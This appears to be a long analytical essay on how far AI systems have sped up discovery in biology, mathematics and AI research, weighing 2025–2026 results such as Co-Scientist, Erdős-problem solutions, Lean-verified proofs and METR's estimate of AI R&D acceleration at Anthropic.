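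The second set of drugs is a better test of whether the system can find something new, because the researchers told it to exclude any drug with earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukemia. Experts picked three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the leukemia cells, though its effect varied widely between cell lines. KIRA6 blocks a protein that other researchers had already considered as a target in leukemia, but not with this compound.

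| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halves growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a leukemia cells and noncancerous TK6 cells, which suggests a dose that might kill one and spare the other. But halving the growth of HL-60 and MOLM-13 leukemia cells would take about five and ten times as much KIRA6, respectively, as halving that of TK6 cells. So KIRA6 might at best help against some forms of the disease. One success in three is also a lower rate than three in five, as we would expect if surprising ideas fail more often, though with eight drugs the difference could easily be chance.

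None of these results shows how much the system contributed. Cancer cells in a dish are fairly easy to kill, so some drugs picked at random would also have worked, and oncologists choosing from the same 2,300 drugs without Co-Scientist might have done as well. The published leukemia experiments don't include either comparison. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that with systems of this kind, a scientist's part can shrink to little more than setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. In the leukemia work, though, people also discarded 25 of the 30 candidates, and nobody knows whether those 25 would have worked.

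A machine might be expected to help most with drug combinations, because nobody could test them all. A list of 2,300 drugs makes about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs in most of Co-Scientist's seven combinations worked better together than separately, but in KG-1a cells some of the drugs interfered with each other. Here too, the useful comparison would be with combinations a specialist had suggested.

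The liver experiments connect two largely unrelated fields. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that Co-Scientist also guided the steps of the experiment, and that the successful drugs had other features that made them good candidates for treating the disease. This work is perhaps the system's closest match to what Patel had in mind, but the evidence comes from lab-grown liver tissue.

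Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such experiments. A drug that works on isolated cells may not reach the right tissue in a patient, may break down too quickly, or may harm other organs. Binimetinib, for example, was the most potent drug in their first set but had already produced poor results in people.

### A bacterial puzzle with a known answer

Co-Scientist's best-known result needed no new experiment, because the scientists who asked the question already knew the answer. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which help spread antibiotic resistance between bacteria. A cf-PICI can build its own protein shell, but it also needs a tail to get into another cell. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have such tails, but each kind of tail usually fits only certain bacteria. The question was how the same cf-PICIs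 had reached many different species.

Penadés's team had found that cf-PICIs use tails from a variety of phages, but had not yet published this. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked it to explain how cf-PICIs spread. Two days later, its highest-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with many kinds of phage tail, which matched the team's finding.

Critics replied that the laboratory had already revealed much of the answer. It had reported in a 2023 paper that these pieces of DNA take their tails from phages, so the remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from phages that infect different species. The laboratory narrowed the search further by asking how something with a borrowed tail could enter so many kinds of cell.

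The critics have a good point that the system had little left to infer, but it still had to make the last inference, and by the researchers' account it ranked the right explanation first. Like Swanson, it combined published findings, so the result is fair evidence that a machine can do this, but poor evidence that it can arrive at an idea the literature doesn't already suggest. This is also a single case, and we can't tell whether the success was typical without knowing how Co-Scientist does on many unpublished findings.

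This was close to the test that Wolf proposed soon afterward, since the system couldn't have read the final result. But Wolf wanted to know whether a model would come up with the right question by itself, and Penadés's team had supplied the question after spending years finding out that it was worth asking. A specialist outside the laboratory, given the same question and papers, might have reached the answer in an afternoon, but nobody seems to have tried this.

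### Robin and an eye disease

The research organization FutureHouse built a system called Robin that goes one step further, because it analyzes the results of its experiments and uses them to propose new ones. *Nature* published the work in the same month as Co-Scientist. According to the preprint, *Robin* (2025), a user gives the system only the name of a disease. It then works in a cycle:

1. Two agents, Crow and Falcon, search papers, clinical trial reports and a database of drug targets.
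2. Robin proposes what might be going wrong in the disease and ranks drugs that might correct it.
3. People test the leading candidates in a laboratory.
4. A third agent, Finch, analyzes the raw data.
5. Robin uses the analysis to revise its hypotheses and suggest the next experiment.

Robin's Crow and Falcon agents use PaperQA2, an earlier literature-search program. OpenScholar's small version scored 5.5 points higher than PaperQA2 on the OpenScholar team's test, so Robin's literature search was good but probably not the best available.

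FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally clears away worn-out parts of the light-sensitive cells, a process called phagocytosis. In this disease, the layer wastes away and the light-sensitive cells die. Robin proposed making the layer better at clearing debris and suggested ripasudil, a drug that blocks the enzyme ROCK. In the laboratory, ripasudil increased phagocytosis. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that a further experiment on gene activity suggested the gene ABCA1 was part of the explanation.

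Research had already connected ripasudil with macular degeneration before Robin proposed it. Doctors already use the drug in eye drops for glaucoma. A 2020 study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, tested it on the same type of retinal cell and discussed macular degeneration as a reason for doing so. A 2022 review of treatments for retinal disease, *The interplay of autophagy and oxidative stress in the pathogenesis and therapy*, had a section on ripasudil, which had protected nerve fibers in rodents. Robin's contribution was the apparently new prediction that the drug would improve phagocytosis.

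Researchers can also find such candidates with little reading, by screening compounds on cells. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform Reveals Inducers of Photoreceptor Outer Segments Phagocytosis*, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) tested compounds on human retinal cells and identified some that increased the same process. In *Epithelial phenotype restoring drugs suppress macular degeneration phenotypes in an iPSC model*, another group screened drugs on cells that mimic the disease and found two that reduced the damage. A screen needs a large collection of compounds and the equipment to test them, so Robin's advantage, if it has one, is that it finds a good candidate in fewer tests. Measuring this would require running both methods on the same cells and comparing how many tests each needed per success.

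These results in cells are still far from a treatment. Glaucoma drops act near the front of the eye and the retina is at the back, so the drug might not reach the right cells in a high enough dose. Clearing more debris also might not help patients, and because macular degeneration develops over many years, a trial would have to follow them long enough to see whether they kept more of their sight.

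### Thousands of agents and a brain gene atlas

In an October 2026 announcement that Smith quotes on Noahpinion, OpenAI described a much larger exercise in machine reading. The exercise used data on how different types of cell across the mouse brain respond when researchers disrupt particular genes. OpenAI divided the work among thousands of agents running on a biology model called GPT-Rosalind. Each agent took one disrupted gene, analyzed how cells had responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI then combined the reports into an atlas that links genes to their effects, relevant papers and possible mechanisms.

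OpenAI's researchers estimate that people would need between a few months and a year to do the same work if they took the genes one at a time. Since the genes can be studied separately, a dozen biologists could divide up a year's work and finish in about a month. The agents therefore mainly saved time on reading that people could have done themselves. That could still matter a great deal, because few laboratories can spare a dozen biologists for a month, and the same agents could move on to another data set the next day.

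The atlas might do more to ease the combination limit. With data on every gene in a common format, a person or a program can look for two genes that affect the same cells in similar ways, even if the people who study those genes have never cited each other. OpenAI says some of the results point to new leads on brain disease.

The agents reproduced findings that people had already made from the data. This is reassuring but hard to interpret, because the agents searched the literature as they worked and may have read some of those findings if they were already in print. OpenAI also reports that the agents' judgments of which results were new and valuable agreed with those of experts who assessed the results blind. This is useful if the aim is to save experts' time. But experts may overlook ideas that are missing from the literature, and a system that agreed with them perfectly would overlook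 those ideas too.

OpenAI says laboratories still need to test the proposed mechanisms. Even Smith, who expects a golden age of discovery, calls AI's results in science so far very minor and preliminary. If the agents proposed three explanations for each of 1,000 genes, biologists would have 3,000 to test, and a laboratory that could test 30 a year would need a century. The value of the atlas would then depend mostly on whether the best explanations were near the top of the list.

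## Open problems in mathematics, 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians can test an idea without growing cells or recruiting patients, so mathematics is the cleanest test of whether thinking limits discovery. As DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a computer can hold the problem, the attempted solutions and the decisive check. Abundant machine thinking should therefore speed up mathematics quickly if a shortage of thought is slowing it. If the cause is instead "fishing out", meaning that the easier problems have already been solved, machines should struggle with the remaining ones much as people do.

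Much of the evidence concerns questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in the 20th century, some with a cash prize. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester (not the economist Bloom who studied research productivity) lists 1,217 of them on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still unsolved.

### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". Bloom's website listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. Weil's post soon disappeared.

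The episode is good evidence that the reading limit exists. Bloom knows these problems as well as anyone, yet he had missed published answers. Such papers are hard to find when the literature is scattered or authors use different terms for the same thing. GPT-5's task was easier than Swanson's because it only had to find existing solutions, not combine results.

But finding the papers produced no new proofs. It may have saved people from working on solved problems, though nobody knows how much effort they were wasting. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, thought at the time that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was searching the literature, and that it had made only isolated progress on hard questions.

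### Points one unit apart

Specialists took a different view of a result that OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026. An unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946.

Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better, so that for large n the number of pairs would stay below n^1.01, n^1.001, or n to any other fixed power above 1. The model proved that some arrangements, as large as you like, exceed one of those powers. Its construction extends Erdős's grid:

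1. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, some distances occur unusually often. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a circle of radius √65 around any grid point passes through 16 others. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances equal to 1.
2. The points of the grid correspond to a number system, the Gaussian integers. The model replaced it with larger number systems, which form grids in many dimensions.
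3. It chose systems with many numbers of size exactly 1. Adding one of these to a point gives another point one unit away, and this remains true after the whole arrangement is flattened onto a plane.
4. It then let the number of dimensions grow. Both the number of points and the number of partners each point has grow exponentially with the dimension, so the second is a fixed power of the first. The extra power is what refutes the conjecture.

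OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof, and he was soon convinced. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified version with comments from nine mathematicians, including Litt and Timothy Gowers. Gowers would have recommended the original proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. In the simplified version, the power is about 1 + 6 × 10^(−38), so the new arrangement is guaranteed to beat the grid only for extremely large numbers of points. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) followed the same month.

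### Joining two fields, long search or a new idea

Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited dimension. He had also thought of letting the dimension grow, but found it "very scary" and made no progress. Smith's claim on Noahpinion that AI regularly combines theorems that "no human mathematician would have thought to combine" therefore goes too far in this case.

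Will Sawin, also one of the nine, explains why the idea looked unpromising. The natural way to generalize the grid is to pick one number system and take more and more of its points. Doing this with any system gives the same bound Erdős already had, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger systems would do better.

Bloom thinks a person would have needed to do four unlikely things: spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory. Most of that theory was already in print. Mathematicians had used similar sequences of number systems to construct codes and pack spheres. The argument that produces the numbers of size 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007.

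Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of growing dimension while keeping the primes bounded. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof about a related distance problem would need a longer list, because it used several surprising ideas. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, gives the model more credit and calls its ideas original and ingenious.

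On balance, the disproof came mainly from combining geometry with number theory and persisting with an approach that people had dropped, though one new step was more than routine. The combination limit explains the delay better than the comprehension limit. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist in the group, believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, and she had never heard of the problem. Litt adds that mathematics may have missed some good results because of specialization.

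This judgment relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which consists mostly of attempts to build a counterexample. Gowers warns that a lot of unseen work could lie behind each written step. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a cleaner test for new ideas, proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. A program would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to the theory mathematicians used to prove it long ago.

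### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A person or a program states the theorem in Lean and then writes out the argument. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked, and it rejects any step that doesn't, however persuasive.

Formalizing a proof in Lean can take an enormous amount of work. The original unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The original proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library, so the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

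Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, and density has several definitions. An AI agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. Someone who understands the problem has to decide which version Erdős meant.

Some results are easier to check. On July 19, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. He said he had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Others could check it by direct calculation, without following a long argument.

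On August 1, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. People and the model prepared the manuscripts, and the model then formalized the arguments in Lean. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. This low figure leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on problems the model didn't solve.

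Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies announce successes and leave out failures. They also rarely disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much people helped.

### A fixed budget for 68 conjectures

Epoch AI, a research organization, designed a test to address most of these complaints. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe how Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough for a solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. They had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

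A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the open problems. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Question | Answer | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
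| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colors, with linked points always different, if two colors very nearly suffice for every finite part? | No, if "very nearly" is strict enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n whole numbers always involve far more than log n different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
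| 571 | Can the most links a network can have while avoiding some pattern grow as any fractional power of its size from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős posed the first question in 1931. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution, and left 63 conjectures unresolved. More computing found more solutions, but the average cost per solution rose, as we would expect if the easiest problems were solved first. Requiring Lean probably lowered the scores, since a model could find a correct argument but run out of budget before formalizing it.

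Problem 548, which Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962, has a surprisingly short proof. A tree is a network with no loops. Suppose a network has n points and m links, and doesn't contain a particular tree with k points. List the points in every possible order, and for each order count the links at the first point. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and the links at all the points add up to 2m, so the total is 2m × (n − 1)!. An induction argument shows that without the tree, this total can't exceed (k − 2) × n!. Dividing by 2 × (n − 1)! gives

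m ≤ (k − 2) × n / 2

so any network with more links than that must contain the tree. The proof relies on counting and induction, which every mathematician knew in 1962. It is the best candidate among these results for a new idea that owed little to distant literature. Adamczewski and Bloom caution, however, that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

The models could also consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, Adamczewski had tried agents with and without such a library, and it made no difference to their success. The test varied little besides access to the literature, so the result is evidence against the idea that systems solve open problems by reading more. But the models had presumably learned a good deal of mathematics in training, and little may have been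 published about those sequences.

### The Navier-Stokes claim

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. OpenAI claimed a proof that such a flow can break down within a finite time.

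As many as 10,000 agents worked on the proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, they took about 88 hours to develop it and another 17 to formalize and verify it. OpenAI checked the proof itself, and DeBardeleben, writing after the October release, still calls it a claimed proof. Outside mathematicians would also need to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem.

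The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data, using their ideas and then spending some $15 million on computing to solve it. OpenAI denies this. Unless someone settles the dispute, we can't say how much the result shows about machines working alone. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticizing OpenAI for announcing the result without allowing time for a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

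### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on October 6, released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%, though some results are only partial solutions and OpenAI published only those it judged significant enough. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

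International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several major claims, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release did not endorse the findings.

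About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements and a citation. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts.

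Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but one day was far too little time to find most errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He found seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

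The best independent evidence comes from Epoch AI's 68 conjectures, because Bloom chose them before the release. By October 29, people or machines had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), up from the five that Astra had solved by the start of September. OpenAI's release accounts for many of the 17. A quarter of these difficult problems, many of which people had studied for decades, were solved in about three months. This is hard to reconcile with the view that mathematicians had already found nearly everything within reach.

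For most of these results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model connected distant fields, searched for a long time or produced a new idea. The company released none of the prompts and summarized only some of the model's reasoning. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed.

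### Signs of a faster pace

The degree-diameter problem provides a rough measure of the pace of progress that doesn't depend on one company's announcements. The problem is to find the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart. With limits of three links and two steps, the largest network has ten points. Researchers maintain a public table of the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of these limits.

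DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in the table between January and October 7, 2026. They affected 80 of the 126 combinations, an average of 2.4 records each. But the table's history is incomplete and undercounts records from earlier years, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the increase. The problem also suits computers unusually well, since a program can propose a network and check it immediately, and mathematicians may learn very little from a slightly larger network.

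Mathematicians also report using AI far more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution in 6%. Some of the rise may reflect greater disclosure, because the Leiden Declaration, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, urged authors in June to disclose their use of such tools. But opinions of AI changed too. In an interview published in December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. In August 2026, he said that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

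### Review by people becomes the slow step

Tao expects mathematics to move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, causing "proof indigestion". He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians accept and use it, and adding it to textbooks, often in a simpler and more general form. Machines have sped up the first two stages most. Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, and it depends on broad agreement among mathematicians about what matters.

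The First Proof project shows how much work review takes. Its second round gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online. Seven of the problems received an acceptable solution from at least one system. Thirty expert referees examined 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. At the same workload, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees, each with the right specialty.

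AI-written proofs can also be harder to learn from. Tao observes that they often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the interesting ones. Human writers usually leave signs of the hard parts, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know to slow down. Information Age describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favorite problems in OpenAI's release but couldn't understand the paper, and would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

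*Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026) described trust in mathematics as moving "from the referee to the Lean compiler". Lean can check each step so that referees don't have to, and better programs will probably help with explanation too. But someone must still decide which of hundreds of correct results are worth learning. When Soviet mathematics reached the West, readers already lacked time for all the good work available, even though the Soviet work arrived over years. Machines have done much to relax the limit on how much people can read when looking for a proof, and that limit now mostly affects people trying to understand one.

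### Truths beyond human understanding

More time could make up for a shortage of readers, but some philosophers think there are truths that people could never understand. Colin McGinn calls this cognitive closure. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, and he argues that human brains, which also evolved for practical purposes, must be unable to understand some truths too. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness, which he thinks has a natural explanation that people will never find.

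Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, replies that McGinn underestimates what people can do with help. Writing extends memory, instruments detect what the senses can't, and mathematics lets people work with ideas they can't picture. People also divide up problems that none of them could solve alone. A visitor 40,000 years ago might have concluded that humans would never learn about bacteria or curved space, yet humans later did so with much the same brains. Boudry argues that anyone who calls a problem permanently beyond human understanding must show that no combination of such aids could bring it within reach.

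He also reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that a dog can't even understand a question about prime numbers, whereas people understand the questions that McGinn says they can't answer. This weakens the analogy with animals, but it doesn't show that every question people can ask has an answer they can follow. Logicians have proved that some short statements have only extremely long proofs, so a person might fully understand such a statement but never get through its proof.

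None of the 2026 results clearly shows a limit on human comprehension. The unit distance proof takes 1.2 million lines in Lean, but it also fits in a few pages that a graduate student with a course in number theory can follow. Shankar called it a very "human" proof. The proof of problem 571 is the hardest of Astra's five, and Bloom expects people to need some time to understand it properly. Mathematicians have taken years to absorb difficult proofs by other people, so it is too early to count this one as evidence of a limit.

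Boudry distinguishes between never finding the right theory and finding it but being unable to understand it. Machines make the second case much more likely in mathematics, because Lean can verify a proof that no person understands. Tao would treat such a proof as incomplete. He quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by enabling people to think more clearly, rather than by producing theorems to meet a quota.

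Tao's standard is good for deciding what to publish, but it is too strict as a definition of progress. Many papers prove theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. A verified proof of the hypothesis would establish all those theorems, even if nobody could explain the proof. Physicists likewise use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, although Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. But an opaque proof can't give people new methods for the next problem. If machines can still extract and use those methods, limits on human comprehension would restrict what people learn from mathematics more than how fast it advances.

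## AI laboratories: more machine reasoning and the pace of research

Companies that build language models can add research labor faster than any university because they can run as many copies of their models as their computers allow. Most of their experiments are software, so their research, like mathematics, should be among the first to speed up if a shortage of thinking is what limits progress. But unlike most mathematicians, they need a lot of computing time to test an idea, and more thinking doesn't supply that.

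### Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

This ratio measures time, and an agent can accomplish much more or much less in an hour than a person can. A day that an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as a full day, and a week's work that it finishes in an hour counts as an eighth of a day. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. So the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI effectively has four times as many researchers as it employs.

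The agents' success rate on tasks researchers gave them rose from January to July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and hardly any of the agents' output was high-level planning. The agents seem to be especially good at fixing broken experiments. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues with such problems, and one stopped after attendance fell. Active experimenters at the company also ran more experiments each in August than in any earlier month on record, though its supply of computing had grown too.

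Anthropic measures how much of its research its model Claude can take charge of. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

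Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Even a perfect count would not measure the speed of research, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while the slowest ones took as long as before.

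### Estimates of the speed-up

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects that its models' capabilities will improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power.

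When Claude Mythos was the only model that stood out from the trend, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In early November, the company still did not claim that AI had doubled its pace, though it told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

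METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured by an index that combines scores on many tests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

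| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September | Anthropic, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times the earlier pace |
| November 5 | METR, from the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| November 5 | METR, overall judgment | About twice, with a range from 1.3 to 3 |
| November 9 | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
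| November 10 | Anthropic, in a share filing | Threshold met |

The last two entries don't contradict each other, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The company based its determination on "what we expect from future models". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company had already crossed the threshold. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

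The estimated pace is nearly twice the old one, which is a large change, and the estimate comes from outsiders with unusual access. It is still uncertain because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from unreleased models, and someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos.

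Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

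Staff estimates are far higher. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These polls are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. But even if the employees exaggerated threefold, their individual gains would still be twice as large as the company's.

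### The slowest step

Computer scientists have a formula for this gap, called Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and machines do a share p of the work s times as fast. The rest of the work still takes 1 − p, and the machines' share now takes p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If machines do 80% of the work 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original time, a speed-up of about 4.8. If the machines' share took no time, the speed-up would be 5.

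Anthropic has used the same law to describe a bottleneck in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote so much code that human review became the constraint.

The formula can also show how METR's result might fit with the staff's estimates. If AI makes people 12 times as productive at the work it helps with, and is responsible for the whole 1.9-fold gain, p must be about 52%. The other 48% of the process would still run at its old speed, so further improvements to the AI-assisted part would add little to the overall speed.

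A different assumption leads to a very different forecast. Economists often use formulas in which a plentiful input can partly replace a scarce one, for example by letting researchers think harder about which experiments to run. A simple version is

speed-up = s^a

where a measures how far extra reasoning can make up for everything else. With s at 12, a value of 0.26 gives the same 1.9.

| Gain on the work AI helps with | Speed-up if 48% of the work stays at its old speed | Speed-up if reasoning can replace other inputs |
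|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.1 | 6.0 |

The figures for October 2026 fit both columns equally well, so they don't show whether Anthropic is close to a ceiling. METR says it found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. That favors the right-hand column, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

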